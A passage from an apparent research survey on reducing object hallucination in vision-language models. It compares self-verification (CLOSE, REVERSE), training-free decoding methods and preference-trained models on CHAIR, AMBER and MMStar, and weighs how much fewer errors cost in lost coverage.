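A detector's vocabulary also limits which objects it can check. DETR detects only COCO's 80 categories, so it cannot confirm or rule out a lamp. MARINE might make a real lamp less likely to appear in a caption, because the prompt directs the model to a list without lamps. CHAIR scores would not reflect this omission, because CHAIR also excludes objects outside those categories. Grounding DINO and SAM3 accept any phrase instead of a fixed list, but they can still fail on rare objects or ambiguous names.

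Many statements describe something other than an object's presence. Zhao, Yu and colleagues measured what a detector leaves out, using a repair method that compares a caption with a list of facts about the image, normally written by Qwen2.5-Omni. When Grounding DINO supplied the list instead, CHAIR-S was almost as good (5.5% against 5.0%), but similarity to human captions, measured by BERTScore, fell from 0.643 to 0.615. The detector's list contained no colours, relations or counts, so the model had nothing to check those claims against.

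Verifiers check positions with other models or simple geometry, and both are weaker than object detection. Woodpecker uses BLIP-2 for positions, and it raised LLaVA's position score on MME only from 53 to 55, while raising its counting score from 95 to 160. Kestrel compares the centres of bounding boxes, which distinguishes left from right but not a cup on a table from a cup behind it, since the boxes may look the same in both cases.

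Some claims can't be checked by looking at the image, such as that a street feels peaceful or that a man is waiting for a friend. When Zhao, Yu and colleagues broke model outputs into single claims, 9.4% of those about COCO images and 13.6% of those in answers to MMHal-Bench were abstract, subjective or causal. Woodpecker prompts GPT-3.5 to ask only questions that can be easily answered by looking at the image, so such claims usually go unchecked.

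## The model as its own verifier

An LVLM can often detect that an object it has just named is absent from the image, so checking an answer does not always require a second model. *CLOSE* (Wang and Lai, November 2026) uses this ability during generation. Each time the model names a new object in a caption, *CLOSE* asks it "Is there a [object] in this image?" and removes the word if the object's presence seems doubtful.

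### Asking about one object at a time

Wang and Lai asked four models whether objects were present in an image. LLaVA-1.5 7B and Qwen3-VL-8B answered "no" for 44 to 62% of the objects they had hallucinated, while all four models answered "no" for only 1 to 9% of real objects. For LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen3-VL-8B, the probability of "yes" separated real from hallucinated objects with an AUC of 0.90 to 0.95.

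The probabilities a model assigns to the words in its caption are a much poorer guide to hallucination. In *Hallucinations Leave a Grounding Signature*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) combined three measures of the model's confidence in those words and reached an AUC of only 0.70 to 0.73, because the language prior can make a model confident about objects that are not in the image.

Liu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Countering the Over-Reliance Trap*, found a similar gap. They told LLaVA-1.5 to describe any element of the image in one word or phrase, and recorded the probability it gave to each object from its caption. This probability reached an AUC of 0.85, compared with 0.69 for the object's probability within the caption. They attribute the difference to the caption text preceding the object, which is absent from the one-word task.

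But their two measurements also use different instructions. Wang and Lai kept the question the same and added the caption written so far, which lowered the AUC by only 0.006 to 0.027. With the caption added, the models changed 14 to 24% of their "no" answers about hallucinated objects to "yes". Asking directly about the object therefore seems to matter more than hiding the earlier text.

Liu, Wen and colleagues' Self-Validation method checks captions after the model has written them. It samples three captions, discards sentences containing low-probability objects and has the model merge the rest. CHAIR-S fell from 50.0% to 22.8% on LLaVA-1.5 7B and from 35.6% to 8.4% on Qwen2.5-VL 7B. F1 rose by one point on LLaVA and fell by about four on Qwen. The method does not check the merged caption, so a rejected object could return. *R-CoV* (2026) also checks finished answers, region by region.

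### Why a fixed threshold fails

The simplest way to use self-asking would be to delete every object whose probability of "yes" is below a fixed threshold. One obstacle is that the scale of these probabilities differs between models. To delete 35% of the objects mentioned, the threshold must be 0.75 on LLaVA-1.5 and 0.9999 on Qwen3-VL-8B, so a threshold tuned on one model doesn't work on the other.

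Qwen3-VL-8B's probabilities are so close to 1 that rounding becomes a problem. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, 55% of its stored AMBER objects had a probability of exactly 1, and a threshold meant to refuse half of the objects would have refused 91%. Wang and Lai had to calculate the probabilities in 64-bit arithmetic to tell them apart.

The other obstacle is that the models answer "yes" for the remaining 38 to 56% of their hallucinations, often with the same confidence as for real objects. No threshold can separate two objects with the same probability, so the system needs another source of evidence. *CLOSE* uses the model's activations. *TruthLens* (2026) also reports that activations separate real from hallucinated objects more clearly than output probabilities do.

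### How CLOSE decides

1. Before deployment, the model describes 100 to 200 unlabelled images. A memory stores each object it mentions, along with the probability of "yes" and the activations at the object's first token.
2. The system looks for four warning signs in the activations. They barely change when a grey image replaces the real one, they differ from those of other mentions in the memory, they have drifted away from the image's own activations since the caption began, or they show hesitation over the next word. It ranks the objects on each sign and adds up the ranks.
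3. It provisionally labels the most suspicious 12.5% as hallucinated and the least suspicious half as real, and ignores the rest. A linear classifier, called the scorer, learns to predict these labels from the activations. The system then updates the labels with the scorer's help and retrains it, ten times in all.
4. When a caption names a new kind of object, the system asks its question with the image but without the caption. The scorer rates the activations from the moment the model wrote the word.
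5. The system converts both results into ranks within the memory, from 0 (safest) to 1 (riskiest), and combines them:

risk = 0.7 × rank by self-asking + 0.3 × rank by scorer

6. If the risk exceeds a threshold, the system deletes the word, bans it and its listed synonyms, and lets the model continue from that point.

Suppose two objects have the same probability of "yes", and it is lower than that of 60% of the objects in memory, so both have a self-asking rank of 0.60. If the scorer ranks one at 0.95 and the other at 0.20, their risks are 0.705 and 0.48. With a threshold of 0.65, the system refuses the first and keeps the second.

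The user chooses what share of objects to refuse, and the system sets the threshold from the objects stored in memory. For a refusal rate of 20%, the threshold is the risk score exceeded by 20% of those objects. The system recalculates the threshold every ten images and retrains the scorer every hundred. Because only ranks matter, it makes no difference whether a model's probabilities cluster around 0.75 or 0.9999. In 18 test runs, the actual refusal rate stayed within 3.3 percentage points of the target. Choosing a refusal rate does not guarantee a particular accuracy.

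The scorer was much more accurate than the warning signs it learned from. On Qwen3-VL-8B's COCO captions, the signs alone had an AUC of 0.78, while the scorer had 0.92. Self-asking reached 0.96 alone and 0.97 combined with the scorer.

Wang and Lai call the method label-free, and they did train the scorer and set the threshold without labels. However, they used 1,160 labelled images to choose which layers to read. Taking the scorer's layer from the middle of the network, which requires no labels, would have lowered the AUC by at most 0.004.

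### Keeping a refused object out

In one test, LLaVA-1.5 described an image of a woman at a restaurant table and included a handbag on the floor that was not in the image. CLOSE rejected the handbag, and the model described the cups on the table instead. The model then generated a mention of a clock, which CLOSE also rejected.

Models sometimes return to a refused object through a misspelling, a related word or another language. After CLOSE banned "bowl" in a kitchen scene, LLaVA-1.5 wrote "bowel". Qwen3-VL-8B named a refused object in Chinese in 83 of its captions for the 1,004 AMBER images, until Wang and Lai restricted it to English after a refusal. A table based on WordNet, a database of English words and their meanings, catches misspellings and related words. Without the table, 4 to 26 captions in each test group of 100 mentioned a refused object again, compared with 0 to 3 when it was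 used.

Repeated attempts trigger larger deletions. The second refusal in a sentence removes the whole noun phrase, and the fifth ends the sentence early or deletes it. These larger deletions remove more hallucinations but usually also remove some mentions of real objects.

### Results on LLaVA-1.5

The table shows the results for LLaVA-1.5 7B on 500 COCO images, with greedy decoding throughout. The original captions mentioned 1,232 real objects.

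| Refusal rate | Hallucinated objects | Real objects lost | CHAIR-S | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 431 | – | 50.0% | 80.1% |
| 20% | 183 | 50 | 29.2% | 77.8% |
| 30% | 92 | 144 | 16.2% | 71.7% |
| 40% | 35 | 276 | 6.6% | 63.0% |
| 50% | 19 | 412 | 3.6% | 53.7% |

The first step removes about five hallucinations for every real object lost. Going from 20% to 30% removes 91 more hallucinations but loses 94 more real objects. The last step, from 40% to 50%, removes only 16 more hallucinations and loses another 136 real objects.

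Most of this comes from self-asking. Self-asking alone, with the same threshold rule and deletions but no scorer, left 210 hallucinations and lost 76 real objects at a 20% refusal rate. At 50%, it left 23 hallucinations, against 19 for the full method. The scorer is therefore most useful at low refusal rates, where it helps the system choose which doubtful objects to keep.

### How many of the errors are real?

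The CHAIR script counted 440 hallucinated objects in Qwen3-VL-8B's original captions, but Wang and Lai found that 127 of these were miscounts. In 80 cases, the script had counted the colour orange as the fruit. Another 44 were mostly verb forms, such as "seated", which the script reduced to "seat" and counted as a chair. Most of the remaining miscounts were negations such as "no dog".

LLaVA-1.5 had only nine such miscounts among its 431 errors. Qwen3-VL-8B's captions are more than three times as long and often use "orange" as a colour. *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (2026) independently reports the same problem with "orange", mainly on Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL2-8B. It also points out that the script would count "people" as a hallucination if a caption called an empty park a great place for people to enjoy the afternoon.

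Wang and Lai then had Claude Opus 5.5 examine the images for the remaining errors, in two independent passes. The table counts an object as confirmed absent only if both passes agreed.

| Refusal rate | Errors by the CHAIR script | Without the miscounts | Confirmed absent | Real objects lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 440 | 313 | 58 | – |
| 20% | 192 | 67 | 8 | 47 |
| 28% | 160 | 38 | 3 | 104 |
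| 35% | 137 | 14 | 0 | 189 |

Only 58 of the original 440 errors (13%) were confirmed hallucinations. They appeared in 54 of the 500 captions (10.8%), while the official CHAIR-S was 57.8%. Confirmation required both passes to agree, which is a strict test, and 99 objects looked absent in at least one pass. Even so, most of the errors CHAIR counts for this model seem to be false alarms. After CLOSE with a 35% refusal rate, CHAIR-S was still 24.4%, because 123 of the 137 remaining errors were false alarms.

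The image check also makes CLOSE look less effective than the third column suggests. In 114 of the 313 cases, the word had another meaning. For example, "vessel sink" counted as a boat. CLOSE uses the same categories, so it would check for a boat, correctly find none and delete a correct description. At a 20% refusal rate, these cases fell from 114 to 3, which accounts for nearly half of the drop from 313 to 67. The count of lost real objects does not include such deletions.

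Mild settings are clearly better when judged by confirmed hallucinations. A 20% refusal rate removed 50 of the 58 confirmed hallucinations and lost 47 real objects. Raising the rate from 28% to 35% removed the last three but lost another 85 real objects.

CHAIR also misses errors that CLOSE introduces. When CLOSE rejected a toaster, an oven and a microwave in one caption, Qwen3-VL-8B wrote "blender" instead. There was no blender in the image either, but CHAIR doesn't count the error because the word is not in its vocabulary. In a test on 500 AMBER images, again judged by Claude, checking only the words in AMBER's official vocabulary eliminated all 159 confirmed hallucinations of those words, but hallucinations of other objects rose from 153 to 210. Expanding the check to 21,451 nouns from WordNet reduced the total from 312 to 9, but the captions named 24% fewer real objects than the originals.

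### Training a model to revise its own text

Other projects train the LVLM to check its own answers. In *Volcano*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2023) trained LLaVA-1.5 to criticise its answer, rewrite it and decide which version is better, for up to three rounds. GPT-3.5 wrote the example criticisms from captions and object lists, and reference answers served as the rewrites.

On MMHal-Bench, LLaVA-1.5 7B hallucinated in 55% of its answers and Volcano in 49%. The rate for Volcano's first answers, before any revision, was 52%. When Volcano always accepted its revision, the rate rose to 56%, so revising helped only if the model could also reject the new answer. This fits CLOSE's premise that these models can judge a statement more easily than they can write a correct one, but the benchmark is so small that each of these differences amounts to a few answers. Volcano took 5.8 seconds per answer,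 compared with 2.7 for LLaVA-1.5.

REVERSE works during generation, like CLOSE. To train it, Wu, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025, *Generate, but Verify*) built 1.3 million samples in which one marker follows each correct phrase and another follows each wrong one. They excluded the words of the wrong phrases from the training loss, so that the model would learn to flag such phrases without learning to write them.

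When the probability of the "wrong" marker exceeds 0.003, REVERSE returns to the last phrase it marked as correct and samples a new continuation, with more randomness on each attempt. If ten attempts fail, it goes back to the previous sentence boundary. It can also add a hint to the prompt listing the suspect phrases. Unlike CLOSE, it does not ban words, because Wu, Gonzalez and colleagues found that banning words often blocked harmless ones such as "a" and "the".

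On LLaVA-1.5 7B, REVERSE lowered the share of AMBER responses with a hallucination from 36.4% to 30.4%. Training alone lowered it only to 36.3%, so nearly all the gain came from backtracking and regenerating. With a threshold of 0.0003, the share fell to 10.2%, but coverage dropped from 51.0% to 26.9%. REVERSE also has the scale problem that CLOSE avoids, since Qwen2.5-VL needed a different threshold, 0.01.

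VGD, by Yang, Liu and colleagues, is more like CLOSE. It leaves the LVLM unchanged, deletes doubtful objects and bans their synonyms. Its classifier uses how much attention each head gives to the image and to the first input token, and was trained on more than 4,000 object mentions labelled by the CHAIR script.

At settings that kept AMBER coverage between 50% and 53%, 30.4% of responses contained a hallucination with REVERSE, 19.1% with VGD and 9.6% with CLOSE. The figures come from different papers, but the unmodified model scored almost the same in each. CLOSE has an advantage in this test because it checks exactly the words AMBER counts, and any substitutes it uses from outside that vocabulary do not affect its score. CLOSE checks only objects, whereas REVERSE can flag any phrase, including wrong colours and numbers.

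Self-asking can also provide a reward for training, as in OSCAR (*Online Self-Calibration Against Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, 2026), which lowered LLaVA-1.5's CHAIR-S from 49.0% to 27.6%.

### Between the families

CLOSE shares features with all three families of remedy. It leaves the LVLM's weights unchanged and would be training-free without its scorer, a small linear classifier trained on the model's own captions using an ordinary processor. Like an external verifier, CLOSE tests claims one at a time and removes those that fail. Unlike Woodpecker, it cannot check a closed model, because it needs the model's logits and activations.

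Self-verification also adds no new information about the image, whereas a detector adds its own ability to recognize objects. A misread object stays in the caption if neither the LVLM's answer nor its activations reveal the error.

This limit is clearest on yes-or-no questions. Wang and Lai ran CLOSE on 8,910 POPE questions with both LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen3-VL-8B, and every answer was identical to the original model's. The check never starts because a bare "yes" names no object. Starting it would not help much, since the system would be repeating the question the model had just answered.

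## Fewer errors or fewer statements

CLOSE loses some real objects because it deletes whatever looks doubtful. A model can also hallucinate less by describing less of the image, without checking anything. If 7% of the objects it names are absent and the errors are independent, a response that names five objects has a 30% chance of containing a hallucination, while one that names three has a 20% chance. Hallucinated objects tend to come late in a description, so leaving out the last few objects also lowers the error rate per object.

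Fazli and colleagues call it risk suppression when a method reduces false claims by getting the model to make fewer claims, without improving how accurately it interprets the image.

### Six training-free methods on three models

Fazli and colleagues tested six methods on the 7B versions of LLaVA-NeXT, LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP. VCD and M3ID are contrastive methods. AGLA adds the logits from a second, partly masked copy of the image, and CAAC reduces the weight of image tokens that receive more attention than their visual importance warrants. CEI adds a context vector to the activations in layer 10, and AFTER shifts the activations of 64 attention heads towards those that a text version of the input produces. The unmodified models used greedy decoding, which is a stronger baseline than sampling.

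The table shows the results for detailed descriptions of 500 COCO images. Each cell gives CHAIR-S, then object recall.

| Method | LLaVA-NeXT | LLaVA-1.5 | InstructBLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 33.0% / 64.7% | 46.6% / 79.6% | 50.8% / 75.7% |
| VCD | 42.6% / 69.9% | 53.8% / 80.0% | 59.2% / 74.8% |
| M3ID | 40.8% / 65.2% | 56.2% / 82.2% | 69.8% / 74.0% |
| AGLA | 29.6% / 59.4% | 55.2% / 78.2% | 51.0% / 72.4% |
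| CAAC | 30.0% / 64.8% | 38.2% / 74.4% | 38.6% / 72.8% |
| CEI | 30.6% / 64.5% | 31.0% / 68.6% | 30.4% / 69.2% |
| AFTER | 25.8% / 62.9% | 39.6% / 76.5% | 30.6% / 69.4% |

On LLaVA-NeXT, CHAIR-S and recall tended to rise and fall together (correlation 0.73), as did coverage and the share of responses with a hallucination on AMBER (0.70). AGLA and AFTER lowered both CHAIR-S and recall, while VCD and M3ID raised both. Only CAAC and CEI reduced hallucination without losing recall, and their gain was about three points.

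Each correlation is based on only seven points, so it would have to exceed about 0.75 to be statistically significant. The CHAIR correlation also depends heavily on VCD and drops to 0.47 without it. The other two models give stronger support on CHAIR, with correlations of 0.90 for LLaVA-1.5 and 0.79 for InstructBLIP. On AMBER, the correlation is 0.77 for LLaVA-1.5 but only 0.20 for InstructBLIP.

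Fazli and colleagues' own methods, CAAC and CEI, lowered recall on the other models. CEI cut LLaVA-1.5's CHAIR-S by a third, but recall fell by 11 points.

Fazli and colleagues suggest that contrastive methods make models over-descriptive by favouring words that depend on the image. The caption lengths only partly support this. LLaVA-NeXT's captions were no longer with VCD (171 tokens) than without it (173), and on InstructBLIP both contrastive methods raised hallucination and lowered recall. AFTER produced LLaVA-NeXT's longest captions, at 216 tokens, but also lowered recall, so length is a poor measure of how much of the image a caption covers. AGLA's results may understate its performance because its code samples at random by default.

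Some results on AMBER are exceptions to the trade-off. On LLaVA-1.5, CAAC reduced the share of responses with a hallucination from 31.3% to 23.0% and lost only 0.4 points of coverage. AFTER lowered the share by one point and raised coverage from 48.7% to 51.4%, although it has an advantage on this benchmark because it uses AMBER data to select its attention heads and train a small network.

All three models date from 2023 or January 2024, and Fazli and colleagues used each method's default settings without tuning them for new models. However, Zhang, Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern on the newer Qwen3-VL-8B. Their method, SAVAA, lowered the AMBER hallucination rate from 59.2% to 51.3% and coverage from 73.6% to 72.1%. PAI raised the hallucination rate to 63.4% and coverage to 74.1%.

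### Effects on perception and reasoning

Fazli and colleagues also ran every combination on MMStar to see whether lower hallucination scores come with better general visual understanding. MMStar has 1,500 multiple-choice questions, 250 in each of six categories, and its developers removed questions that a model can answer without the image. The table shows average accuracy.

| Method | LLaVA-NeXT | LLaVA-1.5 | InstructBLIP |
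|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 33.6% | 32.8% | 32.0% |
| VCD | 35.2% | 32.7% | 28.5% |
| M3ID | 33.5% | 33.3% | 30.8% |
| AGLA | 32.9% | 31.3% | 33.8% |
| CAAC | 33.5% | 32.5% | 29.9% |
| CEI | 33.7% | 31.4% | 28.3% |
| AFTER | 33.1% | 32.4% | 33.1% |

No method improved the average on more than one model. Accuracy in fine-grained perception fell in 14 of the 18 combinations and rose by more than one point in only two. Across all 18, it fell by an average of 1.5 points. Gains in one category often came with losses in another. For example, AGLA raised LLaVA-1.5's score in mathematics by 6.4 points but lowered it in science and technology by 10.4.

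These category scores are very noisy. AGLA's two changes amount to 16 and 26 questions. Each question has four options, so guessing would get about 25% right. LLaVA-1.5 started at 19.6% in mathematics and 25.2% in science and technology, so the gain in mathematics only brought it up to the level of guessing. The science score fell to 14.8%, which is too far below that level to be bad luck and may come from answers that did not clearly pick an option.

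The losses in fine-grained perception are more convincing because most of the scores fell. But each unmodified model's score is the baseline for six methods, so a baseline that was high by chance would make all six look harmful.

MMStar also does not directly test risk suppression, since a model has to pick an option and cannot score better by saying less. Scores on it do not correspond to how cautious each method is. On InstructBLIP, AFTER greatly reduced hallucination and gained 1.1 points on MMStar, while VCD increased hallucination and lost 3.5 points.

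### Comparing fine-tuned models with an early stop

Lee (2026), in *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?*, tested trained methods, which Fazli and colleagues did not. Lee took four public versions of LLaVA-1.5 7B that had gone through preference training and tested how much of their improvement the original model could match just by ending its answers sooner. Of the four, RLAIF-V learned from another model's feedback, CHAIR-DPO from a reward based on CHAIR, CSR from its own scores combined with CLIP's, and HA-DPO from rejected answers with added hallucinations.

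Stopping early is a known way to reduce hallucination. *Less is More* (2024) argues that models learn to write beyond what they can see because they imitate the length of their training captions, and proposes training them to stop before that point. When *Reducing Object Hallucination in LVLMs via Emphasizing Image-negative Tokens* (2026) tested this training on LLaVA-1.5 7B, CHAIR-S fell from 51.4% to 41.0% and recall from 78.7% to 75.0%.

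Lee's control needs no training:

1. The untrained model writes a caption with greedy decoding. At each step, the system records the log-probability of the token that ends the text and of the best other token.
2. It adds a constant to the end token's value and cuts the caption at the first step where the end token would win. If the end token has a log-probability of −5.0 and the best other token has −0.5, a constant of 4.5 ends the caption there.
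3. The text before the cut stays the same, so one caption per image is enough to test every positive constant.
4. Lee chose the constant on half the images, so that the untrained model's recall matched the trained model's, and compared hallucination on the other half.

The untrained model had a CHAIR-I of 14.4% and a recall of 80.5% before any cutting. The table shows the results at each trained model's recall.

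| Trained model | Recall | CHAIR-I, trained | CHAIR-I, untrained but stopped early | Share of the gain matched by stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF-V | 68.4% | 3.4% | 7.7% | 61% |
| CHAIR-DPO | 65.1% | 3.9% | 6.3% | 77% |
| CSR | 66.0% | 5.5% | 6.8% | 86% |
| HA-DPO | 76.2% | 12.1% | 10.6% | all of it |

On another 500 COCO images, the shares for the first three were 58%, 61% and 74%. HA-DPO's gain is too small to calculate a reliable share. On AMBER, stopping matched only 20% of RLAIF-V's gain, because RLAIF-V lost less than two points of coverage there.

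Changing the prompt can have some of the same effect. When Lee asked the untrained model to describe the image "briefly" instead of "in detail", CHAIR-I fell from 14.4% to 11.5%, while recall fell only from 80.5% to 79.0%.

The trained models do not stop early, though. RLAIF-V's captions averaged 93 words and named 2.2 kinds of object, while the untrained model's averaged 90 words and named 3.2. When Lee lowered the end token's score to make RLAIF-V, CHAIR-DPO and CSR write more, they recovered only 2 to 9% of the lost recall. About 95% of the added object mentions repeated something already in the caption. For a wedding picture, RLAIF-V added a sentence about the couple enjoying their cake after already naming the people and the cake.

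Lee tested whether training had improved the use of the image by measuring how it changed the log-probability of each object word in the untrained model's captions. RLAIF-V lowered the log-probability of hallucinated objects by 6.9 and of real ones by 2.7, a difference of 4.2. With an unrelated image in the prompt, the difference shrank to 0.9, so most of it depended on the correct image. CHAIR-DPO's difference was 0.5 with either image. It seems to have learned which words are risky in general, which reduces hallucination but depends little on the image.

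The lost objects are hard to recover without bringing back errors too. The untrained model's captions named about half of the real objects that RLAIF-V, CHAIR-DPO and CSR had missed. Lee took the objects from its captions in which the untrained model was most confident and appended them to the trained models' captions, in sentences such as "There is also a handbag in the image." This brought recall back to within one point of the untrained model's, but 55 to 59% of the added objects were not in the picture. For RLAIF-V, the share of distinct objects that were hallucinated rose from 8.4% to 21.6%, not far below the untrained model's 26.9%.

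### The price in coverage on AMBER

AMBER reports coverage and hallucination together, so it allows a rough comparison of prices across methods:

price = points of coverage lost ÷ points removed from the share of responses with a hallucination

Lim and colleagues report both figures for AVES-DPO, which trains LLaVA on its own verified corrections, and for SENTINEL. For SENTINEL, the ratio is (50.5 − 43.7) ÷ (32.5 − 14.6), or 0.38. The table compares methods on LLaVA-1.5 7B, each with the baseline from its own source. The third row comes from *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Causal Route Gating* (2026). The last row shows REVERSE, which flags and rewrites its own phrases, at its strictest setting.

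| Method | Coverage | Responses with a hallucination | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAAC | 48.7% → 48.3% | 31.3% → 23.0% | 0.05 |
| CEI | 48.7% → 47.3% | 31.3% → 25.7% | 0.25 |
| Causal route gating | 49.4% → 53.3% | 36.7% → 23.2% | none |
| mDPO | 51.8% → 52.4% | 34.7% → 24.5% | none |
| SENTINEL | 50.5% → 43.7% | 32.5% → 14.6% | 0.38 |
| AVES-DPO | 50.5% → 40.8% | 32.5% → 12.6% | 0.49 |
| REVERSE, strict | 51.0% → 26.9% | 36.4% → 10.2% | 0.92 |

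Every row uses the same unmodified model, yet its coverage ranges from 48.7% to 51.8% and its hallucination rate from 31.3% to 36.7%. Differences of a few points between papers therefore mean little, and only the change within each row is informative. For example, Lim and colleagues list scores copied from the mDPO paper beside their own baseline of 50.5% coverage and 32.5% hallucination. Compared with that baseline, mDPO appears to raise coverage by 1.9 points and lower the hallucination rate by 8.0 points, whereas the changes from its own baseline are 0.6 and 10.2 points.

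With either baseline, mDPO does not reduce LLaVA-1.5's coverage, but it does reduce that of Bunny, a model with 3 billion parameters. Wang, Zhou and colleagues found that mDPO lowered Bunny's hallucination rate from 64.9% to 37.7% and its coverage from 75.6% to 67.4%, a loss of 0.30 points of coverage for each point cut from the hallucination rate. Before mDPO, Bunny mentions much more of each image than LLaVA-1.5 does, so it has more coverage to lose.

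The comparison between SENTINEL and AVES-DPO is safer because Lim and colleagues tested both. AVES-DPO has 2.0 points less hallucination than SENTINEL and 2.9 points less coverage. It therefore loses about 1.5 points of coverage for each further point of hallucination it removes, four times SENTINEL's average loss. On LLaVA-1.5 13B, AVES-DPO did worse on both measures, with 17.6% hallucination and 40.4% coverage, compared with 13.2% and 45.3% for SENTINEL.

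Coverage loss thus tends to grow as hallucination approaches zero, and the methods in the table with the greatest loss also removed the most hallucination. A fair comparison would set every method to the same coverage, as Lee did. Lee did not test SENTINEL or AVES-DPO, so it is unknown how much of their gain an early stop could match.

*Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) does not show SENTINEL's loss of coverage, because it reports AMBER's three error metrics but not coverage. Peng, Yang and colleagues instead had GPT-4o-mini rate how detailed the descriptions were, and the score rose slightly, from 8.21 to 8.32 out of 10. The rating prompt contained only the text, so GPT-4o-mini could not detect missing objects. In one of the paper's examples, LLaVA-1.5 described a bathroom with a bathtub, a shower, bottles, a toothbrush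 and a cup. SENTINEL's version kept the mirror and sinks from that description and added the colour scheme, but it left out the shower, which GPT-4V also identified.

How a method treats doubtful objects affects how much correct content its captions lose. Liu, Wen and colleagues compared two versions of their self-checking method, one that discards doubtful sentences and one that picks the best of several whole captions. Discarding sentences always left fewer hallucinations but gave a slightly lower F1. Wang, Yang and colleagues, who mask only the suspicious image regions, kept AMBER coverage slightly above the original 51.0%, while most of the methods they compared lowered it.

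The table omits external verifiers because Woodpecker and Kestrel evaluate them mainly on yes-or-no questions. A verifier that only deletes claims cannot raise coverage. MARINE can, because its detector may list objects that the model would have missed.

### When leaving something out is the better error

How many correct mentions are worth losing to remove one hallucination depends on the harm each error does. If a correct mention has a value of 1 and a false one does harm of 4, the model should name an object only when the probability that it is present exceeds 80%, the point at which the expected benefit (0.8 × 1) equals the expected harm (0.2 × 4). If a false mention does only as much harm as a correct one does good, the threshold is 50%. By the same reasoning, raising CLOSE's refusal rate from 40% to 50%, which removed 16 hallucinations and 136 real objects, is worthwhile only if a hallucination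 does at least 8.5 times as much harm as a correct mention does good.

Medicine, the usual example of a field that needs caution, includes both cases. A model that drafts chest X-ray reports could cause an unnecessary biopsy by inventing a nodule. If a radiologist examines every image, the draft can safely leave out doubtful findings, because the radiologist can add them. If nobody else looks closely, leaving out a real nodule may be the worse error, because readers will take the report to mean there is none and the patient's illness will go untreated.

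In that situation the model should mark the finding as uncertain, for example by writing "possible nodule, needs review". CHAIR gives no credit for this. If there is no fork in the image, "possibly a fork" counts as a hallucination just as a confident claim would. Training a model against such a score teaches it to leave out uncertain details. The coverage figures above come from general photographs, so they do not show how much any of these methods would leave out of a medical report.

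Leaving out details is a poor default in image descriptions for blind people who use screen readers. They cannot look at the picture to find out what is missing, although they cannot spot an invented object either. *MCM-DPO* (2025) describes preference training for these descriptions. A version adapted to ordinary image descriptions reduced LLaVA-1.6's hallucination rate on AMBER by 42.6%, to 27.9% of responses, while coverage stayed the same or rose slightly.

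## Direct comparisons on one model, and what each approach costs

Most papers compare a new method only with others of its own kind. A few compare training-free methods, trained models and external verifiers on one LVLM, usually LLaVA-1.5 7B. The scores in these comparisons often come from different experiments, which makes the comparisons unfair.

### Training-free and trained methods on CHAIR

*SHIELD* (Huang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared seven training-free methods with four trained ones on LLaVA-1.5 7B, with captions of up to 512 tokens. The paper's own method, also called SHIELD, corrects the image vectors the encoder produces and adds a contrastive run on an image altered to mislead the encoder. DoLa and TAME are other decoding methods, while CCA-LLaVA and MCA-LLaVA are versions of the model trained with a modified attention pattern.

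| Method | Trained | CHAIR-S | CHAIR-I |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | – | 48.8% | 14.2% |
| DoLa | no | 47.7% | 13.8% |
| ICD | no | 47.4% | 13.9% |
| VCD | no | 46.8% | 13.2% |
| TAME | no | 45.2% | 14.0% |
| OPERA | no | 44.8% | 12.8% |
| SID | no | 44.2% | 12.2% |
| LLaVA-RLHF | yes | 43.6% | 10.5% |
| CCA-LLaVA | yes | 43.0% | 11.5% |
| Less is More | yes | 40.2% | 12.3% |
| MCA-LLaVA | yes | 38.0% | 10.9% |
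| SHIELD | no | 36.6% | 10.3% |

On CHAIR-S, every trained method beats every training-free one except SHIELD. However, some of the scores probably come from other papers. The scores for VCD and SID are identical to those Huo and colleagues published for greedy decoding, although Huang and colleagues say they ran VCD with sampling. LLaVA-RLHF scores 43.6% here, but it scored 53.6% when Lim and colleagues re-ran it.

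The table also omits the stronger preference-trained models. OPA-DPO, SENTINEL and AVES-DPO all reduced CHAIR-S on LLaVA-1.5 7B to 12 or 13% in their own or each other's papers, though SENTINEL and AVES-DPO lost coverage. SHIELD's lead over four weaker trained models is therefore not evidence that training-free methods now match the stronger trained ones.

Copied scores can also be mislabeled. In *Spotlight and Shadow*, Wu, Jin and colleagues (2026) list MME scores for LLaVA-1.5 with beam search. On all four tasks, these scores match the ones Huang and colleagues give for the same model with random sampling.

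### A trained revisor against cheaper methods

Zhong and colleagues, who developed AdaIAT, timed all the methods they compared on LLaVA-1.5 7B, so they presumably ran the baselines themselves.

| Method | CHAIR-S | F1 | Time per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 49.0% | 77.9 | 110 ms |
| VCD | 45.0% | 78.3 | 307 ms |
| AGLA | 44.2% | 78.6 | 415 ms |
| OPERA | 49.2% | 77.8 | 274 ms |
| PAI | 31.8% | 77.7 | 115 ms |
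| IAT | 29.8% | 76.8 | 112 ms |
| AdaIAT | 31.4% | 79.4 | 114 ms |
| LURE | 19.8% | 74.1 | 916 ms |

LURE leaves the fewest hallucinations but has the lowest F1, and it takes more than eight times as long as greedy decoding because a second LVLM with 13 billion parameters rewrites each caption. IAT can get nearly the same combination of few hallucinations and a low F1 with less computation. With a stronger attention boost than in the table, it reached a CHAIR-S of 21.2% and an F1 of 73.5. Strengthening the boost needs no extra computation.

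The comparison somewhat favours the attention methods. Zhong and colleagues tried many boost strengths for PAI, IAT and AdaIAT on 500 images, and the scores above match those of the best settings they found. They report no similar search for VCD, AGLA or OPERA. Even so, tuning is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 12 points.

Tamjidi, Dastmalchi and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Hallucination Control in Large Vision-Language Models*, compare more kinds of method. Their own method, TTH, looks for objects among the ten most probable next tokens and uses CLIP to rate how well each object fits the image. CLIP's rating counts for more when the LVLM is less certain. They followed the paper on Nullu, the weight-editing method, in choosing baselines, and it is unclear whether they re-ran those baselines. The table shows CHAIR-S.

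| Method | LLaVA-1.5 | MiniGPT-4 | mPLUG-Owl2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 20.4% | 32.4% | 22.9% |
| VCD | 20.3% | 29.0% | 22.8% |
| OPERA | 17.5% | 29.7% | 20.1% |
| Woodpecker | 23.9% | 28.9% | 26.3% |
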